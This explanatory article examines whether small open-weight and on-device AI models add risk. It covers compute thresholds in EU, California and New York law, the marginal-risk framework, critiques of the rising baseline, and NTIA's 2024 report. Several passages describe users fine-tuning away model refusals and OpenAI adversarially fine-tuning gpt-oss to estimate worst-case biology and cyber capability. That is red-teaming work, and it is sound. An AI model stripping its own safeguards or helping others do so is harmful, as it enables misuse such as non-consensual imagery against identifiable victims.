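# Do small, locally run AI models add risk? Marginal-risk arguments and compute thresholds

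## What are open-weight and on-device models, and what do compute thresholds presume about small ones?

Small AI models are those that can run on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Recent laws on advanced AI mostly exempt them or regulate them lightly, because those laws select models by the computing power used to train them, and small models need comparatively little. People who defend that choice often appeal to marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. Critics worry that nobody can monitor or switch off a model on a private computer.

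### Weights, size and training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. To set them, the developer's computers predict each next token, or word fragment, in enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights after every mistake. A model's size is usually given in parameters, which are the weights plus a few other learned numbers, so a model with 8 billion parameters is essentially a file of 8 billion numbers. A foundation model is trained on data broad enough that people can adapt it to many tasks.

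Some developers keep that file on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. (Writers in 2024 mostly called this an "open foundation model".) Publication is hard to undo because the developer can't delete other people's copies.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, with operations per second as the speed. No agreed standard defines what the total should include. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Running a finished model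 takes far less computing per request than training did, which is why a model trained in a data centre can answer questions on a laptop.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to add a skill or remove a habit, and it takes little compute compared with pre-training. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

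### Two kinds of on-device model

An on-device model runs on the user's own hardware. The phrase covers two quite different arrangements.

Some on-device models are built into a phone or laptop by its manufacturer. Apps and users send requests and receive answers through the manufacturer's interface. The manufacturer chooses the model's tasks, can filter its inputs and outputs, and can replace it in a software update, even though the user's data may never leave the device.

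With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run them with software they choose. No company sees the requests. Users can fine-tune away the model's refusals, try an altered version that a stranger has posted, or keep an old version for years after its developer has withdrawn it. The distinction between built-in and downloaded models isn't strict, since a determined owner might copy a built-in model's file off the phone, but it holds for most people.

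Whether a model is downloaded as open weights or built into a device affects how it can be controlled. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models at the point of use. The ratings rest on evidence from commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage, where controls that depend on a platform are less effective. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside the model. The case for worry is much stronger for downloaded weights, which have no platform around them, than for a model built into a phone, which still has one.

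### A worked example

For ordinary language models there is a standard rule of thumb, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more.

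By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's main threshold, 10^25, is about 14 times higher, and California's, 10^26, is nearly 140 times higher. The model's file is 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many laptops, but storing the weights at 4 bits reduces it to about 4 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

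Quantizing a model after training does not change the 7.2 × 10^23 figure, which measures the compute used to train it. Quantization can determine whether a model needs a server or can run on a laptop, but it does not change where the model stands relative to any compute threshold.

There is no agreed cut-off for "small". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used 10 billion parameters in 2024, and a 2026 paper by a researcher at the think tank RAND used 30 billion. Even a 30-billion-parameter model would fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples. Its training would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would need about 56 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The formula behind these estimates is rough. The Commission offers it for dense models, which use every weight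 for every token, and accepts estimates within 30%. Still, a model that fits on consumer hardware will nearly always fall below the threshold.

When a developer distills a small model from a stronger "parent" model, the guidelines don't require it to count the compute used to train the parent. It must, however, count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a parent with 500 billion parameters generated 1 trillion of the small model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this would add 10^24 FLOP and bring the small model's total to about 1.7 × 10^24, roughly one-sixth of the threshold. If the synthetic text is publicly accessible, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to generate it.

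### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy attaches duties to a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* justifies thresholds on the grounds that training compute roughly tracks a model's ability, that developers can estimate it in advance and others can verify it afterwards, and that only very expensive training runs cross a high threshold, which spares universities and small firms. It treats a threshold as a filter for identifying models that need a closer look, not as a precise measure of danger.

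| Rule | Line | Status, December 2026 | Models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | In force | No presumption, but the Commission can designate a model individually |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text: indicator of a general-purpose model | Current, non-binding | Usually outside, unless the model shows real generality |
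| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP for reporting; separately, "tens of billions of parameters" | No longer in force | No reporting duty |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Outside; voluntary incident reports welcome |
| New York RAISE Act | Follows California's definition | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Outside |

The top tier of the EU AI Act covers models with what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline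 in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The 10^23 figure helps a developer tell whether a model is "general-purpose" and so subject to lighter duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave it as the current indicator in July 2026. The 8-billion-parameter example is at about seven times that figure. To justify the figure, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. Six were above 10^23, one was at about that level and one was below. The one below was the largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, but it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest was trained on 36 trillion tokens and was above 10^23. EU law therefore places light duties on many models small enough to run on a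 phone, though free and open-source releases are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold. The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model", one that could pose serious security risks, as having at least tens of billions of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters falls outside this definition, whatever its training or abilities. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

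California then put the 10^26 figure into state law. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor signed an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows the California law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

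The original version of New York's law could have reached smaller models because it covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's definition has no such clause, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York text covers the same models as California's. Even the original clause would have missed most laptop-sized models. Training the 8-billion-parameter example takes about 400,000 chip-hours on the H100, a common chip, if it runs at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $1 million.

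Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

Few models exceed these thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and only two exceeded 10^26, according to estimates used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028. The figures also depend on developers' honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute.

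### What it means to be below the line

The sub-threshold presumption is the working assumption that, because models above a compute threshold deserve scrutiny, those below it are low-risk unless someone shows otherwise. This assumption does not appear in the EU or California texts. The presumption in the EU AI Act applies only above 10^25 FLOP, where a developer who thinks the model is harmless has to produce the evidence.

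The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* include the quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model might therefore qualify if it had a vast number of users, but probably not if only a few hundred fraudsters used it, however much damage they did.

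California's legislators explained in the act's opening findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies "behind the frontier". They cited no test there showing that smaller models are safe. They wrote that such models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027 a state agency must review the act's definitions every year, but it is instructed to keep the definition of "frontier model" at the frontier. If the biggest training runs keep growing, that review seems more likely to raise the compute threshold than lower it.

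The California act considers the kind of harm as well as the size of the model. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An ordinary voice-cloning scam falls far below that level, whichever model produced the voice. The definition also uses marginal-risk reasoning, because it excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

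Other rules don't depend on compute. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, a supplier breaks the ban by marketing a system for that purpose or by marketing one without reasonable measures to prevent it. Suppliers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban can cover a system built on a small model, such as one of the Commission's eight example models, an image generator with a billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

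## How does the marginal-risk framework work, and what did it find?

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get without a foundation model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of the reasoning behind that exclusion and sets out a method for judging what open-weight models add to existing dangers. NTIA used the same approach in its report five months later. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but some worked for companies that release or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

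The framework's definition of marginal risk covers only deliberate misuse, and the baseline can include closed models as well as older technologies such as web search. A model that repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia therefore adds no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones. More people can get access to them, and users can customise them more freely and run and adapt them on their own hardware. The developer can't withdraw them after release or monitor their use. Kapoor and colleagues add that the cost of computing may still keep people from using a model they are free to download. Small models mostly remove that obstacle, so the five properties apply especially strongly to them.

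### The six steps

The framework adapts threat modelling, the computer-security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist. It can be applied, for example, to spear-phishing, in which a fraudster sends scam emails tailored to each victim.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse vector and the likely culprits, including their resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency would use different methods.
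2. Existing risk. The analyst estimates how much harm spear-phishing does without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences. Email providers filter spam, operating systems warn about suspicious files and the law punishes fraud. The analyst asks how well these measures work.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. With the existing risks and defences in view, the analyst looks for evidence of what open-weight models change. If filters catch AI-written scams as often as human-written ones, more fluent scams may add little.
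5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defenders can improve their filters, and they can use AI models to do it.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

The result of the fourth step depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including a hypothetical one where the developer keeps the same model closed and sells access to it. An analyst who uses that baseline must check how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice, because users sometimes bypass those too. The weaker those safeguards are, the less risk the open release adds.

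### The survey of earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to published research. They chose one study for each of seven types of misuse (spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material) and recorded whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven studies were incomplete.

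The gaps were often at the fourth step. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing described the threat clearly but didn't examine whether AI-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading that propaganda through accounts that escape moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense. Lakatos's 2023 study of NCII documented tens of millions of visitors to websites that distribute such images, but made no comparison with Photoshop or face-swapping software.

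The only study to cover all six steps was a 2023 analysis of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues, which found that open-weight models were adding to a serious harm. It had a measured baseline, with less than 1% of the material on forums dedicated to sharing it being computer-generated and photorealistic. Most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and the study explained why watermarks and monitoring would be hard to enforce on a model that anyone could alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the 2024 paper, reported that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making such material.

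Kapoor and colleagues say that the incomplete analyses in the other six studies aren't necessarily flawed, but don't demonstrate added risk by themselves. They don't rule it out either. The survey also sampled only one study per vector, and some of the studies never set out to compare open-weight models with anything else. It is good evidence that researchers had left important questions unanswered by early 2024, but weak evidence about how dangerous open-weight models were.

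While the evidence is missing, Kapoor and colleagues would have policymakers fund research first and consider further measures if the marginal risk proves significant. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* defends a similar default for powerful open models, arguing that regulators should permit them unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. But by the time researchers have measured the harm an open model does in use, its developer can no longer withdraw it.

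### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues also ran two misuse vectors through all six steps themselves, and called the results preliminary.

One case was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers have done this for years with fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and with free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders have to worry about every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. They scan their own code, pay outsiders to report bugs and layer their protections so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open-weight models. Keeping a model closed wouldn't necessarily help, because a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Defenders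 could also use the models, and had better access to the systems they were protecting. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

That verdict covers only finding flaws, not writing malware, which they said needed a separate analysis. It also rests on three stated assumptions: that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that improving models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved a great deal since February 2024, so we can't assume the verdict still holds.

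The other case was digitally altered NCII, where there was also plenty of existing risk. People had long made such images in Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used older machine-learning techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image models added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared a fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill could use it. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, but users of an open-weight model can easily remove the block. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several real incidents with identifiable victims and judged the marginal risk considerable.

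They were also pessimistic about defence, partly because of the models' size. Many prominent image generators could already run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. Defenders could still act downstream, against people who distribute models made specifically for NCII and platforms that carry the images.

In these two cases the verdict depended on the misuse vector, and ranking the models by size would have reversed the order of risk. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated vulnerability detection, the low-risk case, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model spotting a known flaw in a piece of code. Even at 4 bits per weight, that model takes up about 35 GB, too much for most laptops. The considerable risk came from models that fit on a phone. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and a larger model will usually be more useful to a criminal for tasks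 that need a lot of knowledge or reasoning. But these cases do show that being small can count against a model at the fifth step, even if it counts in the model's favour at the fourth, which is the only step a compute threshold takes into account.

### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or account for what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. It covers only known risks, so it can't assess misuse that nobody has thought of. It can identify a useful defence but can't ensure that anyone provides it. Reducing NCII, for instance, would take cooperation between model developers, social media companies and sites such as CivitAI, where users share customised image models.

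The restriction to deliberate misuse matters as well. Accidents fall outside it, and the authors set aside scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

### The rising baseline

The most persistent criticism is that repeated use of the method can miss a large total increase in risk. Suppose the risk from some kind of misuse starts at 100 on an arbitrary scale, and each new model adds 10% to the risk before it. The first release brings the total to 110, the second to 121 and the tenth to 259. A rule against any release that adds more than 15% would allow all ten if it compared each model with its predecessor, but it would block the second if it measured every release against the original 100.

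Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert review, that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk" could lead developers to accidentally release something unacceptably dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the concern. Alaga and Chen's 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, traces the problem to the choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed at a world without modern AI systems, for example one with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as they become more dangerous. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the lack of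 a shared baseline as an unsolved problem.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger goes further in a newsletter post called *marginal risk is bs*. He argues that a developer whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level of risk through several smaller steps, each of which passes a marginal-risk test. Increases from competing companies add up too. If ten companies each add 1% to the total risk in a month, it rises by about 10%, and at that pace it would more than triple within a year. Krueger also objects on moral grounds that one laboratory's poor safety practices don't excuse another's.

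One reader challenged another part of Krueger's arithmetic, a rough estimate that each of three developers would account for about a third of the danger. In the reader's example, each developer is 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone and has a 10% chance of making it safe, and the first to build one determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is then about 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Krueger conceded that the estimate was naive. But the corrected figures help Krueger's broader case, because they show how small one developer's contribution can look when the total danger is enormous.

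Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call marginal risk a generally sensible approach in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate absolute risk, but it is often possible to compare two models. Marginal risk is also the right quantity for some decisions. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can't recall the models that others have already published, and needs to know what this one would change. However, a low marginal risk doesn't show that the total risk is tolerable.

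The objection also applies less to the 2024 framework than to how people have used the idea since. Kapoor and colleagues define the second and third steps as the risks and defences that exist without open-weight models. Following that wording means comparing open-weight models as a group with a world that has none, which leaves earlier open releases out of the baseline. The baseline still includes closed models, however, and they keep improving. The problem is worst when a developer compares a single release with everything already available.

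If a post-AI baseline includes the most capable existing models, and the analyst compares only capability, a small model will almost never appear to add risk, because a larger model can nearly always do more. The small model then passes the test no matter how much harm people do with it.

Williams and colleagues offer a solution to this problem in their discussion of companies that weaken their own safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. Total misuse risk then stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They doubted that these conditions would generally hold. The same test applies to small models. A free model on a fraudster's own laptop can add risk without offering any new ability if the alternatives cost more, need more skill or come from a company that closes suspicious accounts.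 This was largely what happened with NCII, where Photoshop could already produce the images but few people could use it well enough.

### How developers have applied it

OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 after a study that explicitly used the marginal-risk framework. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered the model to see how capable a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the altered model with three leading open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

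In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and slightly above the other open-weight models overall. In cybersecurity, no version of it beat o3. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the comparison probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it should have. The researchers didn't alter the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they understated what an attacker could already get from them.

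They nevertheless urged developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. They wrote that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release making a clear jump. If progress continued at a similar pace, even small-scale open models might reach OpenAI's High level.

The study provides less evidence about small models than about large ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, and Wallace and colleagues tested the 120-billion-parameter version because it was more capable. At 4 bits per weight, that version needs about 60 GB of memory, while the 20-billion-parameter version needs about 10 GB and fits on a single consumer graphics card. The larger model's scores are a reasonable upper limit for the smaller one's abilities, but they don't measure how many more people can run the smaller one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores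 as the only influence on marginal risk, though ease of use might also matter.

By November 2026 marginal risk had also become part of a release policy for open-weight developers, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework matches precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them calls for standardised tests and shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and self-regulation by the community and industry. The document mostly concerns models at or near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else.

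They handle the rising baseline better than most. They warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, and add fixed "red lines" in areas such as biological and cyber threats. Developers should not release a model that crosses one, whatever rival models can do. Without those red lines, the three levels would have the weakness that Krueger describes. As the best closed models improved, a model with the same abilities would drop from the middle level to the lowest and call for fewer precautions, even though a criminal could do just as much with it.

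The framework's account of who misuses models also fits poorly with its lightest level. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Models that cost less to run, they say, take less effort to turn to harmful ends. Small models cost the least to run, yet nearly all of them would fall into the level with the fewest checks.

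## What did the 2024 US government report conclude, and where did it leave small models?

The US government studied open-weight models two years before Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework, but its study left out most small ones. Section 4.6 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and then to advise the president on their risks and benefits and what to do about them. NTIA published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency held two public events and received 332 written comments, and it based much of its analysis on them.

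NTIA read the order's "tens of billions" of parameters as a cut-off of 10 billion, so its study did not cover a model with 8 billion.

### Which risks counted

NTIA adopted marginal risk as its yardstick, as many commenters had urged, but it defined the term more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues did. NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions that a risk had to meet:

1. It is greater when a dual-use model's weights are widely available than when they are closed.
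2. It is greater for dual-use models than for non-AI technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond what already published weights make possible.

Comparing larger models with smaller ones makes the smaller ones part of the baseline. Suppose a fraudster can write equally convincing scam emails with an open 8-billion-parameter model and an open 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model adds no marginal risk by this test. Nobody then assesses how much risk the smaller model itself adds, because it isn't a dual-use model.

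The comparison had a sensible rationale. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in its comment that smaller models "carry similar risks" and that controlling their spread would be much harder, if not impossible. If that is right, restricting large models achieves little, since criminals can turn to small ones. But this argument works only if small models are dangerous enough to substitute for large ones. A low marginal risk for large models could therefore mean either that small models are harmless or that they already cause most of the harm.

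The condition about future releases is also practical, because restricting weights works best before anyone has published them. But the condition includes every earlier release in the baseline, so critics can object that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA anticipated part of this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe open model, and that the risks of open and closed models both need managing.

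### The strongest finding concerned small models

NTIA's firmest finding of added risk from open models was about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Its reasons largely matched those of Kapoor and colleagues, but it also emphasized that the volume and speed of production increased the risk beyond that of both closed models and existing technologies. It concluded that the number of images could overwhelm moderators and police. However, the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

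NTIA's example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the cut-off. The agency knew of no open text-to-image model above 10 billion parameters, and it acknowledged that its whole discussion of harms to society extrapolated from models too small to be in the study. It could extrapolate this way because that chapter used Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk, which doesn't mention size. The finding would have met NTIA's own second condition only if larger models made the problem worse than small ones already had.

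NTIA mentioned these images again when it listed the arguments against restricting weights, noting that the models used to make them were "well below" 10 billion parameters. This is a good argument against a restriction that starts at 10 billion parameters, which would miss those models, but it doesn't show that models below that size are low-risk.

Political deepfakes raised the same difficulty. Most open models that could make them had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and NTIA observed that people could make deepfake videos on a personal computer. It judged that the larger open models might not make the problem much worse, because people could already use closed models.

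### Doubts about counting parameters

In its chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA lists the exclusion of many highly capable small models as a limitation of its cut-off, and concedes that parameter count may not track performance. Better training methods can give a small model abilities that once required a large one. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which didn't exist when Biden signed the order, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, but only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition.

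NTIA did not apply the size threshold to biological design tools, which help scientists design things like proteins and DNA sequences. It wanted sufficiently capable tools "of any scale" discussed alongside dual-use models. Some of these tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters, but they can generate new biological information, whereas language models mostly provide information that is already available.

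The report proposed that the government consider ten factors when deciding which models to watch. These included the model's parameter count, its training compute, the quality and confidentiality of its training data, its number of users, its measured abilities and the kinds of information it could process. NTIA accepted training compute as a first filter, much as defenders of legal compute thresholds do, but expected any numerical measure to become outdated.

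NTIA also noted that size affects enforcement. Large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, operated by companies that can act on takedown requests. Small models are less likely to depend on such companies.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation

The rest of NTIA's findings on misuse were much less definite, and they describe the models of mid-2024.

NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet. Elsewhere in the same discussion it called that comparison unclear, and it listed the effect of model size among the questions for further research. It thought future models might be more dangerous if they reasoned better over many steps or were trained on confidential data. Even then, an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

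The report also called the marginal risk of cyberattacks uncertain. Criminals already had free hacking tools and might not bother to change their methods. NTIA suggested that the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people, which don't obviously need a very large model.

Assessments of the disinformation risk were mixed. Open models could make propaganda cheaper and better adapted to its audience, but NTIA noted the objection that propaganda is harder to distribute than to produce. Kapoor and colleagues had raised the same objection.

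### The recommendation to monitor

NTIA considered three policies: restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on weights were appropriate at that time or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government leave releases unrestricted for now and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. This conclusion applied to dual-use models, so it did not establish that small models are safe.

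The government would monitor risks in a repeating cycle. It would collect evidence by funding research, encouraging or in some cases requiring audits, and testing leading closed models to preview what open ones would soon do. It would then evaluate that evidence against thresholds set for each risk. If a risk crossed its threshold, the government would restrict access to models or intervene elsewhere, for instance with better phishing filters or controls on dangerous materials. NTIA admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do much of this.

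An appendix illustrates the cycle with the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. Evaluators ask how much expertise a person still needs when using the model, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. In the example, the government should do nothing if the person needs a doctorate and the supplier is lightly regulated. If someone with a master's degree could succeed with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered this only as an illustration, but neither question depends on the number of parameters, so evaluators could ask the same questions about a laptop-sized model.

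### The policymaking runway

The cycle needs time to work, and NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the period between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Once the ability is in published weights, the government may never be able to withdraw it.

In comments to NTIA in 2024, organizations disagreed about the length of the runway. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta said that nobody could give a general figure.

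Recent estimates of the gap are shorter. The latest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), compares models on a common index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

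Other measures give somewhat longer lags, especially for hacking:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | General ability, average since January | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

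The research organisation Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was slightly longer than its previous one from October 2025. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the lag had narrowed after being between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives the later cyber figure, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The evidence doesn't show a steady decline, but every figure in the table is shorter than the nine months between Biden's order and NTIA's report.

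These measurements cover the strongest open-weight models, whatever hardware they need. An ability usually takes longer to reach a model that fits on a laptop, but NTIA defines the runway as ending when the first open-weight model gains the ability, even if only a data centre can run that model.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the mandate behind NTIA's work, but the government still tests some open models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered, among other things, the model's ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and four days before the company planned to publish the model's weights.

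Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a dispute about whether Washington should restrict Chinese open-weight models. One index ranked it third among all models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, were "on the table". Officials also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

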